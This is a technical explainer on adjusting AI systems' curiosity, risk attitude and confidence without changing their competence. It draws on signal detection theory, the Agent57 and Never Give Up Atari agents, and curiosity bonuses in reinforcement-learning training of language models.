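# Tuning an AI's curiosity, caution and confidence independently of its competence

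## What counts as tuning a trait separately from competence

Researchers who evaluate AI systems use the word capability, or competence, for what a system can do, and propensity, or trait, for what it tends to do. Two systems with the same knowledge may differ in how often they reply "I don't know", and two equally strong game players may differ in how readily they try an unfamiliar move. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 traits that may shape the behaviour of AI systems, including risk aversion, intrinsic motivation and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge.

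Three traits matter most when a system must act without full information. Exploration drive is a tendency to seek new or informative situations beyond what the immediate task reward calls for. Risk attitude is how an agent trades off the average outcome of a choice against the spread of its possible outcomes. Confidence is the probability a model assigns, in its outputs or its words, to its answer being right.

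Developers often have reason to change an AI's curiosity, caution or confidence without changing its competence. A program that searches for new drug molecules may need to try odder candidates, while an AI medical assistant may need to decline more questions. A setting is whatever the developer or user changes to shift the trait, such as a number in the training code or a line of instructions. Whether a setting can change only the trait depends partly on what we mean by competence.

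### Competence and the vocabulary of training

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions. By this definition, a model that declines a question it would have answered correctly is no less competent, even though declining lowers its score on an ordinary test. To measure competence, a researcher has to remove the option of declining or otherwise ensure that the model attempts the task.

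Some of the settings act during training and others act afterwards, so explaining them requires a few machine learning terms. An agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, and its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. A reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Most policies today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

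A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train it on a large body of writing and then usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on narrower data or on a reward to shape its behaviour.

A steering vector changes a language model's behaviour without further training. It is a direction that a researcher adds to the model's activations, the lists of intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) built one by averaging a model's activations over 25 questions on which its confidence was high and subtracting the average over 25 on which it was low. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the difference would reflect confidence and not accuracy.

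### Where each trait sits in an agent

Exploration drive has the most direct formal home. Many reinforcement learning systems generate an extra reward for novelty or learning, the intrinsic reward, and add it to the reward for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form:

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

The scaling factor η is the setting. At zero the agent has no exploration drive, and as η rises the agent gives up more task reward for the sake of novelty. What counts as novelty is a further design choice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for learning about its environment, and distinguishes it from rewards for mastering new skills. It also describes a simpler exploration bonus, which is high whenever the agent visits an unfamiliar state.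 (Agent57, a game-playing agent, uses adjustable rewards of this general type.)

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates risk attitudes with bets that have the same average payoff. One pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Another pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both average 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either. A risk-averse agent takes the smaller bet because its outcomes are closer together, and a risk-seeking agent takes the larger one.

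The standard way to give an agent a risk attitude is to have it maximise the average of a utility function, which converts each payoff into a measure of how much it is worth to the agent. The function's curvature sets the risk attitude. For example, if utility is the square root of the payoff, a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with even odds has an average utility of 5, halfway between 10 and 0. A sure payoff of 25 also has a utility of 5, so 25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For an agent whose utility equals the payoff, the certainty equivalent is 50. If utility is the square of the payoff, the certainty equivalent rises to about 71, and the agent is risk-seeking. The three agents differ only in the exponent of their utility functions. They agree on the odds and payoffs and can do the arithmetic equally well.

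Clatterbuck and her co-authors do not favour using a curved utility function to represent attitudes to risk. They describe two diners who agree on how much they value a fashionable restaurant and a dull one, and agree that they have a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable one, yet choose differently. On their view, the diners share the same values but differ in their approach to risk, whereas a curved utility function treats the risk attitude as part of the values. The curved function is still practical for someone who wants a setting, because one number can control it. Economists have a convenient family of such functions, those with constant absolute risk aversion, and at least one group has trained language models on choices derived from it.

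A model first forms some degree of confidence in its answer, then compares that confidence with an answer threshold. It answers if its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise abstains, meaning it declines to answer instead of guessing. Kumaran and colleagues report evidence that language models work roughly this way when they abstain. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious by lowering its confidence or by raising its threshold, and someone who sees only the answers may not be able to tell which of the two has changed.

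### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates two properties that people often lump together as "confidence". Sensitivity is how well an observer's evidence distinguishes one case from another. Criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before switching from one response to the other. Two radiologists can be equally good at telling tumours from shadows, yet one may report a tumour on weaker evidence than the other.

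A question-answering model's sensitivity is how reliably it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

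Suppose a model answers eight questions. Its five right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, and its three wrong answers have confidences of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 of the 15 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 11/15, or about 0.73. Suppose a developer then moves the threshold.

| Answer threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
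|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 88% | 71% |
| 0.55 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 63% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 100% |

Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, falls from 100% to 25% as the threshold rises. The model looks far more careful, but its knowledge and the order of its answers don't change, and AUROC is 0.73 in every row. If a test counted only right answers, a careless reader would see the drop from five to two and conclude that the model had become less able.

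Calibration, another distinct property, is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to a set of answers, about 70% of them are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A cruder check, which *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treats as a measure of bias, compares mean confidence with overall accuracy. The model in the example does well on this check, with a mean confidence of 64% and an accuracy of 63%.

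A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and vice versa. If the same model assigned 62.5% to every answer, its calibration error would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help in deciding which answers to trust. Squaring every confidence in the example preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, but lowers mean confidence to 47% and makes the model badly underconfident. With the threshold still at 0.55, the model then answers four questions instead of five.

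So only part of what people call confidence is a candidate for separate tuning. In principle, the overall level of confidence and the threshold can move freely, but the ranking is closer to a skill. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues from signal detection theory that a system's ability at the task limits how well its confidence can sort its right answers from its wrong ones, so the ranking depends heavily on competence.

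A setting that seems only to move a threshold may also change the answers themselves. Sampling temperature controls how much randomness enters a language model's choice of each piece of text. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature only shifts the criterion, using three small models, 8,000 factual questions and seven temperatures. The criterion shifted as predicted, but AUROC also rose by between 0.07 and 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and accuracy fell. One model went from 59.2% correct to 33.6% on one set of questions. This happens because temperature changes which answer the model produces, as well as the confidence attached to it. The same is true of any language model that samples its answers, though larger models may well lose a different amount of accuracy.

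### Exploring without a taste for novelty

Exploration raises a harder problem, because an agent with no drive to explore will often explore anyway. Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.6 per try, and an unknown option gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with even odds. An agent with one try should take the known option, since the unknown option averages only 0.5. An agent with two tries should start with the unknown option. If it gives 1, the agent takes it again for a total of 2. If it gives 0, the agent switches to the known option for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, against 1.2 for taking the known option twice. The agent's first choice changes because it has a second try in which to use what it learns, while its taste for novelty stays at zero.

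Beliefs have the same kind of effect. With a single try, the unknown option is worth taking only if its chance of success is above 60%. That threshold falls to about 43% with two tries and 20% with six. Two agents with identical settings will therefore explore to different degrees if they hold different beliefs about the unknown option or expect a different number of tries.

Psychologists can separate these causes in people with the Horizon Task. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes it, participants play games with either one choice or six. When they have only one choice, they can't use anything they learn from it, so any preference for or against the lesser-known option reflects a liking or disliking of ambiguity. Researchers use that as the baseline and attribute the additional exploration in the six-choice games to the longer horizon. The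 same logic applies to the agent above. When it has only one try, a novelty bonus worth more than 0.1 would make it choose the unknown option, and that choice would be fairly clear evidence of an exploration drive.

But this is clean only if the agent is risk-neutral. Suppose the agent instead applies the square-root utility function from earlier to its total payoff. With two tries, the known option now yields a utility of 1.095, while trying the unknown first yields an average of 1.094, so the agent sticks with the known option. A developer who made the risk setting more cautious would therefore also reduce exploration, without changing the weight on novelty.

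Experiments confirm that exploration can appear without any setting for it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to maximise reward on a three-lever slot machine whose odds stayed the same for about 30 rounds at a time. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the trained agent reached 0.70, ahead of Thompson sampling (0.61), a standard method with exploration built in. The score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every round, and to about −0.05 when the researchers cut the agent's memory to almost nothing. This fits the arithmetic above, since information has no value to an agent that cannot use it again.

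Another of their results fits less well. Agents trained to maximise only the current round's reward kept exploring in the slot-machine task with no appreciable loss, although their score in a maze-like task dropped from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the continued exploration to agents acting almost at random when they have little evidence. If so, some exploration comes from neither a taste for novelty nor a calculation of the information's value, which makes it even harder to infer a drive from behaviour.

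### Why competence may move with the trait

The most serious obstacle to independence arises during training, because a reinforcement learning agent's exploration determines what data it learns from. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that this holds for learning systems generally, and that an agent which explores less thoroughly cannot be expected to gain more capabilities. They also describe a familiar problem in which an agent finds behaviour that works tolerably well, collects mostly data that confirms it, and never reaches anything better. Their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the mechanism is hardly in dispute. Too much curiosity can also cause problems, because an intrinsic reward changes the objective. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* warns that a bonus which never fades may pull the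 trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Some designs therefore shrink η during training.

A separate difficulty is that the right amount of a trait is often part of doing the task well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make this the basis of a measurement model. More capability always helps, or at least does no harm, but a trait can be too weak or too strong. They ask which is best out of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average, and both a reckless agent and a timid one will miss it. In their model, each test question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success for a system with trait level θ is proportional to

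σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The product is a hill with its top midway between l and u. As u goes to infinity the far side of the hill disappears, and what remains is the standard formula for a capability.

If Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are right, changing an agent's attitude to risk must change its scores on any test that involves risk. A drop on such a test is therefore no evidence that the agent has lost competence. A stable score on a test without risk is only weak evidence that the agent will cope when risk matters. A sensible comparison of competence uses tasks that the trait barely affects and gives the system every reason to try.

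### Three tests for a setting

A setting counts as tuning a trait separately from competence if it passes three tests.

The setting has to move the trait by degrees. A setting that only switches between two behaviours is of limited use, and so is one whose effect jumps or reverses partway. For example, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve language models written instructions at seven levels, from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, and compared the requested level with the measured level. The correlation was 0.90 or higher in eleven models. In the twelfth it was 0.41, and the measured trait did not rise steadily with the instruction. Instructions to answer beyond the model's knowledge, or to hold back, worked about as reliably.

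Competence must stay constant while the trait changes. The same experiment cannot show whether a model strongly instructed to be cautious would still solve hard problems, because its questions were deliberately easy. Using easy questions is good practice for measuring a trait, since a wrong choice would then reflect the trait and not a lack of skill.

The change also has to transfer, which means that a trait set in one kind of situation appears in others. A model that learns to refuse risky bets about money might still take big risks with someone's files. The evidence from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is only suggestive. They found that a statistical predictor of models' success on unfamiliar benchmarks improved when it had ratings of how much each question called for traits as well as for capabilities. The gain was small (0.019 in AUROC) but appeared in ten of twelve models. This indicates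 that traits matter to performance on new tasks, but it doesn't establish that a trait shifted by an instruction in one task will stay shifted in another.

How hard the competence test is to pass depends on whether the setting acts during or after training. During training, changing η or the reward alters the data or what the system learns from it, and so produces different weights. Competence may rise or fall as a result, and the only way to find out is to train the system at several settings and measure each version. A setting that acts after training leaves the weights unchanged. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat the text around a question and the procedure for sampling answers as background conditions. On that view, an instruction or an answer threshold cannot remove a capability from the model, but it can keep the capability from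 showing.

The boundary is not sharp. A threshold applied to finished answers doesn't change them, but a steering vector alters the computation that produces them, and may cause errors that the unsteered model would not have made. A conditioned policy, a single trained network that takes the trait setting as an extra input, falls on both sides of the boundary because its user can change the setting at any time without retraining, but the network had to learn during training how to behave well at each value.

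## Agent57: a game-playing agent with adjustable curiosity

Agent57 is a reinforcement learning agent that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2020. It was the first such agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used collection for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Its network holds 32 versions of its policy that weight novelty and points differently, and the agent switches among them as it learns. It is therefore a conditioned policy with curiosity as one of its settings.

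### Curiosity as prediction error and as learning progress

Some games give no points until the player has made hundreds of correct moves, so an agent that learns only from points may never score. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards an agent can generate for itself. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trace two of the main ideas to papers the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Both ideas use a model that predicts what will happen next. One rewards the agent according to the size of the prediction error, which draws it towards situations the model can't yet predict. The other rewards the agent for learning progress, meaning how much the model's predictions improve.

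Rewarding prediction error and rewarding learning progress have different effects when an outcome is truly random. If an agent can toss a fair coin as often as it likes, the best possible prediction is a 50% chance of heads, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore collect 0.25 per toss forever, while one rewarded for learning progress earns nothing once its model has learned that the coin is fair. Researchers call the prediction-error agent's failure the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching television static because the next frame is unpredictable.

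Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects keys and dodges hazards across 24 rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

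Learning progress avoids the trap but takes a lot of computation on a large scale. Burda and colleagues proposed an alternative, random network distillation, which keeps the prediction error but changes what the model predicts. A network with random, frozen weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network does well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The correct answer depends only on the current screen, so random events can't keep the error high. The resulting agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for human players.

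The choice of bonus may have mattered less than that score suggests. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that an older bonus, based on estimates of how often the agent has seen similar screens, matched newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge when the researchers tuned each method on that game. However, their version of random network distillation left out some refinements that had contributed to the original result.

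### How Agent57 produces and weighs its curiosity

Agent57 takes its curiosity reward from Never Give Up, an agent DeepMind had published a few weeks earlier. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) began with a weakness that random network distillation shares with older methods: every screen of static counts as new, even if nothing interesting has happened. They trained a network to work out from two successive screens which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network has to represent what the agent can influence, and representing anything else doesn't help.

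"Never Give Up" tested the idea in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. An agent using random network distillation learned to avoid the walls but explored little, because stepping back and forth was enough to produce new colour patterns. The Never Give Up agent followed each branch as far as it could, then backtracked to find another.

The intrinsic reward is the product of two parts. The first is novelty within the current episode, which is usually one play of the game. The agent keeps a memory of the situations it has met in the episode, and this part of the reward is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has met a similar situation. A fourth visit earns half as much as a first, and a hundredth earns a tenth. The memory starts empty in each new episode, so this part of the reward never fades permanently. The second part is lifelong novelty, which the agent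 measures by random network distillation. It ranges from 1 to 5 and falls towards 1 as a situation becomes familiar over many episodes.

The agent then multiplies the intrinsic reward by β, the scaling factor from the previous section, and adds the result to the task reward. Agent57 learns a policy for each of 32 values of β, from 0 to 0.3. Each β is paired with a discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step of delay. The policy with β = 0 uses a discount factor of 0.9999, so a reward 10,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The most curious policy uses 0.99, so a reward only 100 steps away keeps about the same share. The designers paired the numbers this way because novelty rewards arrive constantly, whereas points may come long after the actions that earned them. The network receives the pair's index as an input alongside the screen.

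Never Give Up already had 32 such pairs in one network. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made two main changes to it. The first concerns how the agent estimates the value of an action, which is the total reward it can expect to follow. Never Give Up used a single network to estimate the combined value of points and novelty, and training could fail when the two rewards differed greatly in size or regularity. Agent57 uses separate networks and adds their estimates:

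value of an action = value in points + β × value in novelty

The Agent57 paper proves that, for an idealised learner, the separate estimates lead to the same best policy as a single combined estimate. Any difference in practice must therefore come from how well real networks learn.

The second change determines which pair the agent uses. Never Give Up collected the same amount of experience at every level of curiosity, regardless of the game. Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. Before each episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 pairs, favouring those that have recently produced high scores and those it has tried less often. Half the time during training it picks at random, because the best pair may change as the agent improves. It measures success only in points, so it favours curiosity to the extent that curiosity has recently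 raised the score.

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) had already adjusted curiosity during training in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a population of separate networks with a weight that moved towards novelty when scores stalled and back towards the task reward when scores rose. On a simulated walking task with no misleading rewards, this method did about as well as training on reward alone.

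### Results on the 57 games

Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average human score. The comparison below includes two DeepMind agents that have no curiosity reward: R2D2, on which Never Give Up was based, and MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game. It also includes a version of R2D2 to which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added a bandit that chose only among discount factors.

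| | Agent57 | Never Give Up | R2D2 | R2D2 with bandit | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 51 | 52 | 54 | 51 |
| Average score, counting anything above 100% as 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Median score | 1,933% | 1,360% | 1,936% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile of scores | 117% | 64% | 50% | 93% | 0.03% |

MuZero had the highest median score but played some games, such as Venture, no better than random. Agent57 scored lower on a typical game but had no such failures.

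R2D2 with the bandit gives the best indication of what curiosity contributed, because it had none. It outscored Agent57 on 44 of the 57 games, though often by a small margin. It fell short of the human benchmark on three games, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which are all known for giving rewards only after long sequences of actions. On Pitfall! it scored 0, while Agent57 averaged 18,756. Curiosity thus seems to have been essential for a few games and unnecessary, or mildly harmful, for most of the others. The comparison is imperfect because Agent57 also had to learn more policies and arranged its networks differently.

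The Agent57 paper also reports the effects of adding or removing individual parts on ten difficult games. Without the separate value networks, Agent57's capped score fell by more than 20%. Adding the bandit raised R2D2's capped score by nearly 20%, and produced a smaller gain for a version of Never Give Up that already had separate networks. Letting the agents learn from stretches of 160 steps instead of 80 slowed early learning but slightly improved final scores.

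The game Surround shows why the separate networks mattered. Two players leave trails and try to trap each other. Scores run from −10 to 10, and random play gets −10. R2D2 scored 10, while Never Give Up scored −9.3 despite being built on R2D2. Trapping the opponent earns a point but sends both players back to the start, whereas wandering keeps producing new screens, so earning points and seeking novelty require opposite behaviour. Never Give Up could not learn both in one network. Adding separate value networks raised its score to 9.8, while adding only the bandit raised it to −7.6.

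Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reproduced the conflict by placing an agent in a room that contained only a coin. Picking up the coin earned one point and ended the episode. An agent seeking points should therefore go straight to the coin, while an agent seeking novelty should avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the researchers raised the maximum β, Never Give Up's policy for β = 0 increasingly failed to collect the coin, even though that policy gave novelty no weight. Separate networks largely removed the problem. The researchers point out that the conflict would disappear if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, since both policies could then begin by taking it.

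### Faster and cheaper successors

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on its last game, Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEME, that cut this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Across the games, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average, and at least nine times fewer on each one.

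Two of MEME's changes affect how separate the different degrees of curiosity are. Agent57 used each episode to train only the policy that had played it, but MEME trains all its policies on every episode. MEME also returns to a mostly shared network with separate outputs for points and novelty, because two full networks need more computing resources and cannot share basic visual features. Other changes keep the training stable, but Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the two outputs no longer strictly represent the value of points and the value of novelty. MEME therefore keeps curiosity and task skill less separate within the system than Agent57 did, but it learns much faster. Its final scores were less extreme, with a median of 1,185% after a billion frames.

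Later work has looked for ways to get a family of exploratory policies with less computation. In *β-DQN*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) object that systems like Agent57 need more computing power than most researchers have access to, and that novelty bonuses often do worse than occasional random actions in games where exploration is easy. Their agent learns one additional function that estimates how often it has taken each action in each situation. The β in the name refers to this function, not to a curiosity weight. The agent uses this function and its value estimates to build policies that try neglected actions to different degrees, and a bandit again selects one policy for each episode. The degree of exploration matters only when the agent picks an action, so adding more policies doesn't increase the computation needed for training. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier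 methods on simplified Atari games and small grid worlds.

Other researchers have continued to improve the novelty signal. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for instance, replaces the fixed target of random network distillation with samples from a probability distribution to make the bonus more consistent. The general approach has also spread beyond games, to curiosity bonuses for language models and to networks that take a level of risk as an input.

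### Whether β changes only curiosity

Agent57's 32 degrees of curiosity, set by β, are not evenly spread. By the published formula, only seven values of β lie between 10% and 90% of the maximum, because the designers deliberately concentrated the rest near the two ends. The published comparisons of behaviour cover only the least and most curious policies, so they don't show that exploration rises smoothly in between. Choosing a more curious policy also means choosing a less patient one, because each β has its own discount factor. R2D2 made large gains from adjusting the discount factor alone, which suggests that this second change is substantial.

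Testing whether competence stays constant would require varying β in a trained network and measuring skill separately from the pursuit of points. No published experiment on this family of agents appears to have done this. The closest is in *Never Give Up*, where Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran each trained network at β = 0 and β = 0.3 on all 57 games but measured only the score. The higher setting lowered the average score in 45 games, raised it in 11 and left one unchanged. For comparison, they also trained a version of R2D2 with the same learning rule but no curiosity reward.

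| Game | Trained without curiosity | Trained with curiosity, run at β = 0 | Same network, run at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 398,600 | 451,900 | 449,000 |
| Boxing | 100 | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| Breakout | 840 | 559 | 388 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
| Surround | 9.8 | −9.6 | −7.3 |

The last two columns differ only in the setting used after training. The setting made almost no difference in Q*bert, but in Boxing it turned a nearly perfect player into one that barely won. It is unclear from this drop whether the curious policy lacked the skill to box or did something other than land punches. The network could still box at β = 0, so it had not lost the ability under the previous section's definition of competence. The curious policy scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because an agent must pass up easy points to reach the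 second level. High curiosity evidently did not stop it from jumping, climbing and avoiding hazards.

The first two columns show less favourable results. Both report agents that play only for points, but one of them learned alongside curious policies. That agent became far better at Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, worse at Breakout and hopeless at Surround. Setting β to zero after training could not recover a skill that the network had never learned. The curious policies affected the agent mainly through shared weights, since Never Give Up trained each policy only on episodes played with the same β. Agent57's separate value networks removed the worst of the damage in Surround, but its 32 policies still shared weights within each network.

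Curiosity can produce competence without any task reward. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Never Give Up on novelty alone, it averaged 383 points on Breakout, compared with about 30 for a human. Breakout requires the player to keep a ball in play, which also lets the agent see more new screens. In Pong, the same training produced an agent that lost most of the points it played.

The most useful amount of curiosity also varies between games. In the Agent57 experiments, the bandit generally selected a high β throughout training on H.E.R.O. On Beam Rider, Gravitar and two other games, it started with curious policies and shifted towards more patient, score-seeking ones. In *Never Give Up*, maximum β values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gave average scores on Pitfall! of about 3,300, 8,400 and 1,300, although the results varied widely between runs. Changing the range of β before training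 is therefore likely to change competence too, and increasing the maximum can either raise or lower it.

A curiosity reward may also alter an agent's apparent attitude to risk. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected the rewards it could reliably obtain, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous situations remain novel because agents seldom survive in them for long. They also let the agent count novelty it might find after a "game over", because an agent whose future rewards all end at death could become too cautious to explore. Both effects come from the design of the curiosity reward, though an observer might call the first recklessness and the second courage.

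There is little evidence about whether curiosity transfers between environments. In the maze experiment, a policy could explore layouts it had never seen, but the mazes all followed the same rules. DeepMind trained a separate copy of Agent57 for each Atari game, and did the same with MEME. The copies had the same range of β but different weights, so the network playing Pitfall! could not use what another had learned about exploring Montezuma's Revenge. The effect of a given β also varies between games because it depends on how many points a game awards.

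## Rewarding curiosity in language models

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and receives a reward if the answer is right. This training greatly improves scores, but tends to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. In 2025 several groups responded by adding curiosity rewards, as others had done earlier for agents that got stuck in Atari games.

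### Why rewarding right answers narrows a model

Most of the studies below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

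Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its attempts and by geometry in 10%, and fails in the other 30%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.7, so both methods beat the average by 0.3. In the simplest form of this training, the expected push towards a method is that margin multiplied by the method's probability. Algebra gets a push of 0.18 and geometry only 0.03. The model therefore comes to favour algebra even more, although geometry works just as well.

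Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Taking the exponential of entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Entropy fell sharply at the start of training while scores rose. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. One curve fitted all their runs:

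score = b − a × exp(entropy)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The score rises linearly as the effective number of options falls towards one, reaching its ceiling of b − a when no entropy remains. Cui and colleagues concluded that models gain score by losing entropy, and that developers can predict the ceiling early in training. They limited this claim to training without interventions to preserve entropy, and reported better scores when they restricted the updates that reduce it most.

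Later work has weakened the idea of a trade-off between entropy and performance. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Their model kept improving on competition maths and overtook one they had trained without this reward, whose entropy had collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average score during training ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test. Entropy therefore often falls in this kind of training, but it doesn't have to fall for a model to improve. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) traces the usual fall to tokens that lower entropy consistently outweighing those that raise it.

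Entropy is also a poor measure of useful variety. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two models. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet raised the larger model's score on 500 maths problems from 36% to 71%. Yu and colleagues point out that entropy combines uncertainty in failed attempts, different wordings of one solution strategy, and different strategies. They sorted the valid solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies. This number fell in every trained model for which they report it, by between 0.1% and 16%.

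They also report how many problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. In the larger model, ordinary GRPO roughly doubled single-attempt accuracy, from 36.0% to 71.8%, while the share of problems solved at least once fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. In the smaller model, that share barely changed. Training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Models that kept more methods also tended to solve more problems at least once, but the comparison covers only 11 models from one family, each trained once.

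### Curiosity-Driven Exploration

In September 2025, Dai, Song and colleagues proposed two bonuses in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They had first tried converting each answer into a short code to count how often the model produced similar reasoning. Most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts were nearly useless.

The first bonus instead measures how improbable an answer is according to the model that wrote it:

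B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the question and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. B is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model rewarded for B alone could learn to write gibberish, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus, and ω is a weight that the researchers reduce during training. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, κ = 2 and α = 0.5, then two right answers with B values of 0.2 and 0.6 earn 1.1 and 1.3. Two wrong answers with the same B values earn −0.9 and −0.7. The total reward is therefore highest for the unusual right answer and lowest for the confident wrong one. A reward for entropy can't make this distinction, because entropy depends on all the options at each step, not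 on which token the model picks.

The second bonus needs a critic, a network that predicts from a partly written answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic up to 16 outputs, each trained on a different sample of the data, and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. Outputs trained on plenty of similar cases should agree, so disagreement indicates an unfamiliar case. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus approximates one based on counting.

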